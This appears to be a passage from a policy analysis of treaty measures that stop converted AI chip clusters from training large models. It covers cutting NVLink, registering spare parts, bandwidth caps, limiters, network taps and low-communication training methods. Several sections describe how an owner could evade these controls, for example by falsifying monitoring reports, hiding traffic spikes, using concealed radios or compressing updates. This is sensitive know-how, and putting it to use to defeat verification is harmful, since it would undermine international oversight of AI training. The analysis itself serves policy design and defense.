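Cutting the links inside a rack harms inference because operators spread large models over many chips. Under a common method, tensor parallelism, each chip computes part of every layer. At least once per layer for every token the model generates, each chip sends its results to all the others and waits for theirs, so delays add up quickly.

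Some models do not fit in the memory of a small group of chips. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs 810 gigabytes for its weights at 16-bit precision, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes in total. More chips can help even when a model fits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inference on such models may be most efficient with around 128 linked chips.

The amount of inference a rack would lose without NVLink is hard to estimate. Nvidia reports that NVLink gives up to 2.3 times the decode throughput of Ethernet on large mixture-of-experts models. By that measure, a rack restricted to Ethernet would keep at least 43 percent of its output in the cases Nvidia compared. Nvidia sells NVLink and has reason to emphasize its benefits, so the 2.3 figure is probably high for networks as fast as those it tested. The loss would be much larger if the converter also removed the network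 cards. Nvidia has also advertised a 30-fold gain in inference from moving to 72-chip racks, but that comparison is with older eight-chip systems, so the gain also reflects faster chips and other changes.

In a Blackwell rack without NVLink, the four chips in a tray could still work together. A diagram in *Case Study*, a slide deck by Nvidia engineer Norton (2025), shows that each pair of accelerators connects directly to an ordinary processor, and that the two processors exchange about 150 gigabytes per second. One GB300 tray can hold a model with up to about 1,920 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, according to Nvidia's *Networking Physical Topologies*. An owner could therefore keep running very large models on single trays, though with fewer users or slower answers, so cutting NVLink alone would not be enough to enforce a ban on large-model inference.

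Cutting the links between racks leaves inference mostly unaffected. A rack that holds a whole model only needs to receive users' questions and send back answers, and text takes very little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart estimate that, with ordinary methods, training needs more than a million times as much bandwidth between groups of chips as text inference does, because the chips exchange a correction for every weight. Services that produce images or video need more bandwidth than text services, and cutting the links would also impair models too large for one rack.

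Cutting only NVLink would be a poor choice for a treaty that bans training but allows existing services. It would slow the permitted services, and training would also slow but not stop, because every chip could still exchange data with thousands of others over the network.

The number of chips that stay linked also matters. A Blackwell chip performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a 72-chip rack running at full speed would need about 64 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. Eight H100s would need about four years. Real training runs fall short of full speed, so a rack might take several months, but a government could plausibly wait that long. Cutting the links between racks may therefore be enough for clusters of eight-chip servers but not for newer racks. Dividing each rack into its 18 four-chip trays would raise the time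 to more than three years per tray, but large models would then run less efficiently.

### Which parts to collect

A million Blackwell chips fill about 13,900 racks, which contain about 125,000 switch trays, 55,600 cable cartridges and a million network cards. An inspector who watched the conversion could count these parts as they came out and see them destroyed. But spare parts stored in warehouses could still be used to reverse the downgrade.

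Data centres keep spare switch trays because trays fail. Lenovo recommends a stock of spares equal to 2 percent of the order for customers who want repairs by the next business day. For a million chips, that comes to 2,500 switch trays, enough to restore the links of about 20,000 chips. A treaty register would need to include these spares, the stocks of repair companies and the trays in scrapped racks. The treaty could not simply ban the production of spare parts, because racks that stay at full strength in monitored facilities would still need them.

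The switch trays and cartridges are fairly easy to trace because Nvidia supplies them and has sales records. Each cartridge also has a small memory chip that stores a serial number, which the rack's control software reads. Inspectors could check that number against a register, although a determined owner might copy it onto another cartridge.

Destroying switch trays would probably be more useful than destroying cartridges. A cartridge is mostly copper cable with no processors in it, and Nvidia has published its dimensions and mounting positions through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Another cable maker might be able to copy it, though the signals it carries tolerate little manufacturing error. The switch chips in the trays are much harder to make because they require Nvidia's design and an advanced factory.

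No register could cover the network between racks in the same way, because many companies make network cards, optical cables, transceivers and Ethernet switches, and ordinary data centres buy them in large quantities. Harack and colleagues conclude that owners could easily reconfigure a cluster whose limits depend on network equipment, so such limits need comprehensive monitoring. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections, security cameras and checks on the supply of approved cables. They see some advantage in easy reversal, since governments could restore the links if large training runs became safe, but it would also make the treaty easy to leave.

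## Capping bandwidth so that a cluster can run models but not train them

A group of chips that has lost its fast links to other groups still needs a connection to its users, but a very slow one is enough for text. Governments could therefore leave one connection in place and cap its speed so that it is fast enough to serve a model but far too slow to train one.

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a version of this idea called the "fixed set". As Harack and colleagues describe it, each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a specific, limited set of other chips, so nobody could combine tens of thousands of them for one training run. The RAND version relied on controls in the chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted it to chips already in use by moving the limit into the network equipment. In their example, 128 chips keep fast links to one another,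 and the connection out of the group carries one megabit per second.

### The arithmetic behind a cap

A bandwidth cap works only if training needs far more bandwidth than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights.

At two bytes per weight, one set of training corrections for this model takes up 1.3 terabytes. Each group of chips sends its own set and receives the combined set, so it moves 2.6 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the group needs about 260 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

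For inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed that each chip processes 10,000 tokens per second, roughly the most that current hardware achieves on this model. A group of 72 chips then handles 720,000 tokens per second, which at two bytes per token produces about 1.4 megabytes of traffic per second. Training needs roughly 190,000 times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart had made a similar calculation in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, using groups of 128 H100s. They estimated that each group would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference. They then assumed that a cheat would use low-communication training, in which groups exchange smaller updates less often. If the updates were 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, training would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. To slow even this kind of training by a factor of about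 100, they set the cap at 125 kilobytes per second, just above what inference needed.

A developer could also split one model across many groups, with each group computing a few layers and passing its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart considered a model split across 128 groups, with unusually small results to pass on. Under their cap, it could process 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

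Estimates of the bandwidth needed for inference have changed a good deal since 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy 72-chip rack needs 11 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart would have allowed a larger group of chips, mainly because newer chips and mixture-of-experts models produce far more tokens per chip. Better text compression would reduce the need again. Negotiators would do better to write the method of calculation into a treaty and let a technical body set and revise the cap.

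### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a working version, supervised by Aaron Scher, who had helped propose the limit. They rented two servers, each with two A100s, and joined them with an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the data passing in and out every 15 seconds and sent the counts to a database, which could raise an alarm.

The first jobs were training runs that a treaty might forbid. One trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps across all four chips, and another trained a small mixture-of-experts model. Both averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. The next jobs were permitted work. A 70-billion-weight model generating text produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, peaked near 700 kilobytes per second. Generating five-second video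 clips produced less traffic than generating images because each clip took so long to compute.

They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second based on these results. They used this limit mainly as an alarm threshold, with a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They argue that the 1 megabyte limit would also work as a hard cap.

In their last test, they imitated someone trying to cheat. They trained the 8-billion-weight model again with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, so that each server worked alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic also changed from a steady stream to spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, separated by long idle periods. The spikes were far above the threshold and set off the alarm.

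That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the attempt as naive and made no effort to hide the spikes. A hard cap would have slowed the run but not stopped it. For this small model, moving 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours, while the ordinary run's 10 terabytes took an hour or two at the speeds they measured. The delay grows with model size, so a cap gives much stronger protection for the large models that matter most for a treaty.

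The weakness that Sarbakysh and Moskvin stress most is that the monitored party controls everything. The counting program runs on the owner's servers, and they write that an average developer could falsify its reports without much effort, let alone a government. They list several others:

- Four chips and small models are a poor stand-in for production clusters, which split models over dozens of chips in several ways at once.
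- The monitor watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server. A complete one would also cover the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines.
- Readings every 15 seconds can miss short bursts, although the hourly total and a hard cap don't have this problem.
- They did not test research experiments, which take up much of developers' computing, or non-AI work such as weather simulation.
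- They chose the threshold largely by looking at graphs of their own test runs.
- A cap cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's, and it does nothing about training that fits inside a single group.

Capping bandwidth between groups of chips leaves a serious gap for new racks, because developers can still train a model inside one group. One 72-chip Blackwell rack could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about two months at full speed.

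### How tight the cap should be

Image generation is the hardest permitted use to fit under a tight cap. In the prototype, one image every two seconds used 70 percent of the allowance. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 72-chip rack making images would need about 25 megabytes per second, and more with chips faster than A100s. Scher and Thiergart accepted that many groups might have to handle text only, with extra oversight for the few that produce images or video.

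*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design by the company Lucid Computing, has a much looser cap of 125 megabytes per second in each direction for a 72-chip rack, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimated that text would need at most 5 to 6 megabytes per second, including encryption and web protocol overhead, and that questions full of images could need 30 to 60. The cap is at least twice these estimates, so honest operators should never notice it.

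The table shows how long one group would need under each cap to send a full set of updates for the 671-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight.

| Proposal | Group behind the cap | Cap | Time to send one set of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (Blackwell rack, later version) | 72 chips | about 7,200 GB/s | 0.2 seconds |
| Lucid Computing | 72 chips | 125 MB/s | 3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | one server | 1 MB/s | 16 days |
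| Scher and Thiergart | 128 chips | 125 KB/s | 124 days |

Any of these caps would ruin ordinary training, which exchanges updates at every step, but their effect on a low-communication run varies greatly. If groups synchronise every 500 steps and a step takes ten seconds, they compute for about 1.4 hours between exchanges. At 1 megabyte per second, the run would take about 270 times as long as without a cap. At 125 megabytes per second, it would take only two or three times as long, and compressing the updates would shorten the delay.

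Lucid accepts this gap because it aims instead to stop developers from training models about ten times larger than today's largest, which it estimates at roughly 6 trillion weights. Training a 60-trillion-weight model would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so racks would have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, and exchanging updates less often would not help. Lucid would also send each user's request to a rack chosen at random, so that no rack could reliably deliver data to a particular partner. Auditors would decide which racks each router serves and reshuffle the assignments regularly.

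The company estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. An AI model produced this figure, and nobody has built or attacked the design yet, though Lucid is working on a first version. The factor falls in proportion as the cap rises, so a cap ten times higher would reduce it to 35.

The design would be somewhat less convenient for AI companies, because a model could no longer search the web or run code from its own rack. It would have to write a request as part of its answer, and a separate computer outside the rack would carry out the request and return the result as a new prompt.

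### Limiters that the owner does not control

The next step is to move the limit out of the owner's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs) to cap each server tray's bandwidth. A DPU is a small computer that handles a server's network traffic. Nvidia rates its BlueField-3 DPU at 400 gigabits per second, so the same device can run a link at full speed or limit it to a very low speed.

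Some DPUs can sit in the cable path and rely on the server only for electrical power, a mode that AMD calls "bump in the wire". The server needs no special software, and administrators manage the DPU over the network. A cheating owner who rewrote every program on the server would not change the bandwidth limit, but could still change it through the management connection. Inspectors would therefore have to control that connection as well as the DPU's firmware.

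Newer machines already contain suitable hardware. Nvidia's Rubin racks have a DPU in each compute tray, and Nvidia says dedicated connections from it to the tray's network cards let cloud companies control those cards centrally. A treaty body could perhaps use these connections to cap bandwidth, but it would depend on Nvidia and the cloud company to keep the cap in place. A DPU also affects only traffic that passes through it, so NVLink between a rack's trays would stay fast.

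The limiter has to sit at the edge of each group. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that traffic between machines often stays on the lower levels of a data centre's network and never reaches a device placed higher up. One limiter on a building's internet connection would therefore not stop the racks inside from being used together for training. A million Blackwell chips would need about 13,900 limiters at one per rack, or 250,000 at one per tray.

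Both governments also have to trust the limiter. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya cites researchers who hid a backdoor in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust.

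This problem is easier to solve for a limiter than for most monitoring devices. Lucid suggests that each government could build its own limiter and install the two in series. The slower one then sets the speed, so each government needs to trust only the device it made. The owner can encrypt all traffic before it reaches either device, because a limiter can count data without reading it.

The remaining danger is a connection that bypasses the limiter. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could be enough for a group to join a training run. They suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming and unannounced hardware inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less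 than 1 percent of the cluster's price. The inspectors would cost extra for as long as the cap lasted.

### Network taps

A tap copies or records the traffic on a cable, while a limiter only restricts how much can pass. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list physical prototypes by Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026). In the simplest use of a tap, inspectors log the questions sent to a server and the answers it returns. They later rerun a sample on a separate cluster, and if the answers match, the server was probably running the model its owner declared.

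*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The owner keeps the data, and an auditor can later demand any part of it and check it against the recorded hash, so the owner cannot substitute false data. This provides evidence of what the cluster did, but the paper does not settle which work a treaty should permit or address undeclared chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have inspectors examine random samples of such records in rooms with no outside connection.

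Taps can show which model a server is running, which caps cannot, but they demand much more from the owner. Lucid lists the obstacles to rerunning work, which include getting identical results from chips whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, and persuading developers to let a trusted facility hold their model weights and users' unencrypted data. Caps are quicker to install and reveal less, so governments might begin with them and add taps as the technology matures. Lucid presents its design as such a first phase.

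### Loading a model breaks the cap

Before a group can serve a model, it has to receive the weights, which are about as large as one set of training updates. Scher and Thiergart calculated that loading Llama 3.1 405B through their cap would take about 75 days. In the July prototype, the initial load exceeded the 1-megabyte limit even for a much smaller model.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that opens the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, in view of a camera. At 400 gigabits per second, the 671-billion-weight model would load in about half a minute. But if the connection opened in both directions, groups could use that time to exchange training updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading, unlike training, sends data only inward, so a connection that let data in but not out would be considerably safer.

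They also suggest first sending the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, where someone checks that the model is permitted before it enters the cluster. This is slower and more intrusive, but it would let inspectors control what the chips run as well as when they load it. A group with its own storage drives would need to do this only once per model. Lucid proposes that inspectors limit those drives, because extra storage makes it easier to train large models inside the racks.

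### Reinforcement learning

Bandwidth caps are based on the assumption that training consists mostly of exchanging updates, which is less true than it was. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training computation might shift towards inference that produces data for later models to learn from. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* takes the pessimistic view that restricting communication might hardly slow AI development if developers rely on reinforcement learning.

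Sarbakysh and Moskvin left the question for later work, along with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small part of a model and so produces much smaller updates. Lucid excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a single rack from its claims. A cap is therefore best suited to preventing pretraining, the first stage, in which a large model learns from huge amounts of text. It does much less to stop a developer who already has a strong model from improving it.

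Strict control over which models are loaded onto the chips would restore some of the cap's effect. Reinforcement learning changes the model repeatedly, and every chip that generates attempts at the training tasks needs a reasonably recent version. If inspectors admitted only approved models, a developer could not openly send new versions to thousands of racks. This would hinder a developer less if they did all the work within one rack. The natural way to check for that would be to tap the rack's traffic and rerun samples of its work.

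### Limiters compared with removed cables

After inspectors remove the fast network cards and optical cables, the owner needs replacement parts and several days' work per rack to restore them. But the ordinary connection left for users is usually at least 1 gigabit per second, according to Scher and Thiergart. That speed equals Lucid's loose cap and is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's own cap. Removing the hardware without also capping bandwidth would therefore stop ordinary training between racks but leave low-communication training feasible.

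A limiter can bring the remaining connection down to any speed, but it is easy to bypass. An owner who expels the inspectors can reconnect the fast cables the same day if they are still in the building. Under the counting formula used earlier for converted chips, the share the owner could restore before other countries reacted would be close to 1, so chips behind a limiter should count at nearly full strength. With the cap, other governments still know what the chips are doing while supervision lasts, which fits the MIRI draft's plan for limits inside monitored facilities.

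The two methods work better together. Inspectors could remove the fast network between racks, collect the parts, and fit limiters to the slow lines that remain. To train at scale, the owner would then have to find new network equipment and install it in thousands of racks, which takes longer than moving a cable and is easier to notice.

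## Training that needs little communication

How tight a bandwidth cap must be, and how long it stays useful, depends on how good low-communication training methods become.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of developer who might use low-communication training. Large companies want to train one model across several of their own data centres. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single sites, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Inspectors who know of such sites could cap the fast lines between them, much as they would cap the links between racks. Small companies and volunteers pool their chips over the ordinary internet. Their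 work matters more for downgrades because it shows how much training is possible over slow connections.

### Train alone, then average

Most of this work builds on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. Each group of well-connected chips holds a full copy of the model and has its own portion of the training text. The groups then repeat these steps:

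1. Every group starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for H steps, with no traffic to the others. In the main experiment H was 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared weights, and the next round begins from the result.

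The update rule is:

D = average over all groups of (W − Wₘ)

V′ = μV + D

W′ = W − α(D + μV′)

W stands for the shared weights and Wₘ for the weights of group m after its H steps. V is the momentum, a running record of earlier rounds, and α and μ are fixed settings. Suppose one shared weight is 1.00 and four groups finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.88. The average difference is 0.09. With α = 1 and no momentum, the new shared weight is 0.91, the plain average of the four groups' weights. Momentum pushes the weight further if earlier rounds moved it the same way. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging gave poor results and that momentum helped a lot.

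With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on the same amount of computation while sending 500 times less data. Its prediction error (perplexity, where lower is better) was 15.02, against 15.30 for the ordinary run. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the error by only 2.9 percent. Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times the computation but lowered the error only from 15.02 to 14.96.

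These were small experiments. The largest model had 400 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 1,700 times as many.

### Streaming and compression

DiLoCo divides total traffic by H, but each exchange still sends the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out this traffic, which lowers the peaks but not the total. The groups split the weights into fragments, exchange each fragment at a different step, and keep training while the data is in transit. In the July 2026 prototype, spikes in traffic revealed the DiLoCo run. An alarm that looks for spikes could miss a streamed run, but a hard cap or an hourly total would work as before.

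Continuing to train during the transfer can avoid only a short wait. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that the recommended overlap for the streaming method is at most five steps, because results worsen beyond that. If a step takes ten seconds, five steps cover only 50 seconds of a transfer that a cap could stretch to hours. When the same paper tested the overlap without the fragments on models with 1.5 billion weights, training broke down after about 500 steps with one group of settings and 900 with another.

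Google has since removed the need for groups to keep pace with one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central server collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends back updated ones, so a failed or slow group does not stop the rest. Google did this to make training more reliable. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 decoupled groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for ordinary training that adjusted to failures. Companies will therefore keep improving these methods even if no treaty gives anyone a reason to hide training. A decoupled run would also survive if inspectors found and closed a few of its sites.

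Developers can also compress the updates by storing each number with fewer bits, sending only the largest changes, or both. Each group adds what it did not send to the next round, so small changes still count eventually. The Covenant-72B run of 2026 used all of these methods. It sent the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

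### The traffic formula

The bandwidth that a group needs to avoid waiting is:

average traffic = bytes exchanged ÷ time between exchanges

At two bytes per weight, one exchange for the 671-billion-weight model moves about 2.7 terabytes, counting both directions. If exchanges are 500 steps apart and each step takes ten seconds, training needs about 540 megabytes per second. At 1 megabyte per second, one exchange takes 31 days, while the 16 days given earlier for the same cap covers sending alone. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, one exchange takes two and a half days.

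Compression shortens these times. The 146-fold reduction is relative to 32-bit numbers, so it is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers used here, and the exchange shrinks to about 37 gigabytes. The table shows how much longer a compressed run would take than one with no waiting, assuming ten-second steps and a limit shared by both directions.

| Limit on each group | Full exchange | Compressed exchange | Run time, exchanging every 30 steps | Run time, exchanging every 500 steps |
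|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 248 days | 3.4 days | 980 times as long | 60 times |
| 1 MB/s | 31 days | 10 hours | 120 times | 8 times |
| 12.5 MB/s (100 megabits/s) | 2.5 days | 49 minutes | 11 times | 1.6 times |
| 125 MB/s (1 gigabit/s) | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 2 times | 1.06 times |

The right-hand column combines the 500-step interval of the main 2023 experiment with Covenant-72B's compression. Nobody has published a large run that uses both, and Covenant-72B communicated every 30 steps. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would slow training severely with the settings that developers have demonstrated, but a cap at the speed of a good office connection might hardly slow it.

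### What developers have trained so far

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls the first globally trained model with 10 billion weights. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time. The run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, used roughly 630 times as many. INTELLECT-1 was also weak for its size. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B from 2023 scored 41.7.

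Training in separate groups loses time to waiting and also makes less progress per operation. The main evidence is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which measured how this loss of efficiency changes with the size of the model and the number of groups. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes from these results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase lost another third, 10,000 groups would need six times the operations of an ordinary run. The loss shrinks as models grow, so it is smallest for the large models that a treaty would mainly aim to prevent.

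*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes by far the strongest result so far, a model with 72 billion weights trained in a run open to anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A blockchain system scored each participant's updates and paid for the useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in any round. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges that took about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

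The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on some other tests, such as common-sense sentence completion, with 80.6 against 84.3. The two models learned from different data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of slow links. But the run shows that training over the internet can produce a respectable model of this size.

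The speed of the links is less clear. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At their compression ratio, each group's update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to upload, twice the reported pause. Each group also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, about 38 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, eight times higher. By these estimates, a group moved about 40 gigabytes in each 21-minute round, an average of 31 megabytes per second. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the transfers would have added 11 hours to each 20-minute round.

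The headline compression figure also does not hold for downloads unless a server combines the groups' updates and compresses the result again. Without that step, each group sends one small update but receives one from every other group, so its download traffic grows with the number of groups. The table above assumes that downloads are as small as uploads, which favors the developer.

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, in 2025, took about 140 times as many as Covenant-72B. Even developers well below the frontier use more than Covenant-72B did. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, announced a training run on 18 trillion tokens by Marin, an open-source project with a team of ten. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, that run comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times Covenant-72B's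 total.

Reinforcement learning can also run over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that volunteers around the world helped to train this way, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines. Most of them only ran the model and returned its attempts at tasks. They could use a version a few updates old, so slow delivery of new weights did less harm than in pretraining. It would still do some harm, because sending one group a new copy of the model at 1 megabyte per second takes 18 hours at two bytes per weight.

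### How far it could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown about 5-fold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

Epoch AI concluded that today's decentralized training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but would not catch up with frontier training this decade, mainly because someone has to assemble the chips. It was fairly confident that bandwidth would not be the obstacle. It looked at two precedents for pooling computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, which would give about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would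 buy enough AI chips for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a different developer, a rich organisation that buys its own chips and hides them in groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents, joined by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. Rahman works at MIRI, which wrote the treaty draft. Under the simulation's assumptions, hardware for a run of 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft bans training, would cost $1.6 million. Hardware for a run of 10^25 would cost $31 million, and for a run of 10^26 it would cost $3.8 billion.

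The simulation starts from the raw number of operations and multiplies it by efficiency factors for infrequent exchanges, compression and the drift between groups. Drift causes the largest loss in most cases. Two groups keep 80 percent of their computation, 34 groups keep 37 percent and 625 groups keep 15 percent. Epoch AI's rule of thumb would give 34 groups about 50 percent. Rahman is therefore more pessimistic about the technology than Epoch AI, and reaches the more worrying conclusion only because a determined organisation can buy more chips to compensate.

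A government with converted chips would be more like Rahman's developer than Epoch AI's volunteers, because it would not have to gather the chips. If a treaty let it put a million downgraded H100s in ordinary offices with ordinary internet connections, the scarcity that Epoch AI's argument relies on would disappear.

Memory limits cause a further loss. Each group must hold the whole model, which takes about 14 bytes per weight during training, so 16 H100s can train a model of at most 91 billion weights. A developer who uses 10^25 operations on a model this small trains it about ten times longer than its size justifies, and the extra training adds little. After adjusting for this, Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run produces a model only as good as one that an ordinary cluster could train with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The equivalent figure for a $441 million run is 1.2 × 10^25, so spending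 more than eight times as much yields less than twice the effective training.

Rahman nonetheless concludes that hidden training could match current frontier models. The simulation gives this only weak support, because its best adjusted result is a third of the estimated computation behind GPT-5, and frontier models have since advanced. Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh for moderately overtrained models, which are cheaper to run, but the $3.8 billion run trains its model 51 times longer than the model's size justifies. Rahman also fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 groups, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many groups. The compression setting comes from Covenant-72B, so the question of how downloads grow also applies here. The finding that a hidden network could pass 10^24 operations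 looks solid because it needs only two groups, but the figures near 10^26 are much less certain.

### Very low caps

Rahman lists bandwidth caps among the countermeasures that do not work, because capping everyone's internet connection would be intolerable to the public and impossible to police. However, the simulation suggests that low bandwidth is a serious handicap. The table gives the cheapest hardware that reaches 10^25 operations at each connection speed.

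| Connection | Groups of chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

The cost rises 90-fold as the speed falls from 100 to 10 megabits per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed 1 megabyte per second, which is 8 megabits and lower than the last row of the table. Scher and Thiergart's cap is lower still. Inspectors could impose such speeds on a known building full of declared chips, but not on a city. The cost figures do not carry over directly to 72-chip racks, because Rahman's groups are small. A rack has far more computing power and memory, so a government would need many fewer racks than groups.

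Keeping converted chips in monitored buildings therefore matters more than the exact bandwidth cap. Inspectors can limit the links in those buildings enough to make the known training methods very slow. Once a chip leaves, its owner can buy any connection for it, and removing its NVLink and network cards does not prevent the kind of training that produced Covenant-72B.

For chips that leave, it is probably better to cut memory. Rahman recommended a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, treating the MIRI draft as counting only arithmetic speed, but the draft's definition already contains that limit. The limit rules out the best hardware for hidden training, such as 50 old A100s, which have 4,000 gigabytes in total. It would be a modest obstacle for a government, since Rahman estimates that it would require about five times as many groups for a model of equal quality and raise the cost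 of a 10^25 run by about half.

Removing memory from the chips would limit training further. Sixteen H100s that each keep two of their five memory stacks hold 512 gigabytes in total, enough at the same ratio to train a model of about 36 billion weights. Spending 10^25 operations on it would be about 60 times more training than its size justifies, and in the simulation only about a fifth of the computation is useful at 51 times. The owner could split a larger model between groups of chips, but the groups would have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout training. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis has compressed these results up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-weight model this way. The method suits larger models better, because computation grows with the square of the model's width while this traffic grows in proportion to the width.

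### How long a cap stays useful

A treaty would also change how long a developer is willing to wait. While chips and methods improve quickly, a run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later on better equipment. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest worthwhile run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At today's rates it gives a run of about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed hardware progress to 6 percent a year, software progress to 50 percent and spending growth to 3 percent, it would give 740 days. A cap that makes training five times slower is decisive in the first case but much less so in the second. But a two-year secret run gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies two years to find it, which Rahman thinks would push developers towards shorter runs.

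Better training methods would weaken any fixed bandwidth cap, and negotiators could lower the cap only so far, because the permitted work also needs bandwidth. A busy 72-chip rack needs about 1.4 megabytes per second to serve text. Suppose the cap is set at that rate and a developer trains the 671-billion-weight model under it. With Covenant-72B's settings, the run would take about 90 times as long as it would without waiting for communication. Exchanging every 500 steps with the same compression would reduce that to six times as long, and a tenfold improvement in compression would reduce it further, to one and a half times.

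The margin is therefore wide for methods that developers have used at scale, but thin for a combination they could plausibly get working. A tenfold gain is plausible, since Covenant-72B's compression was nearly ten times what Rahman had assumed before its release. Negotiators who rely on a cap would need to test new training methods against it regularly and have another limit ready for when one of those methods works within the cap.

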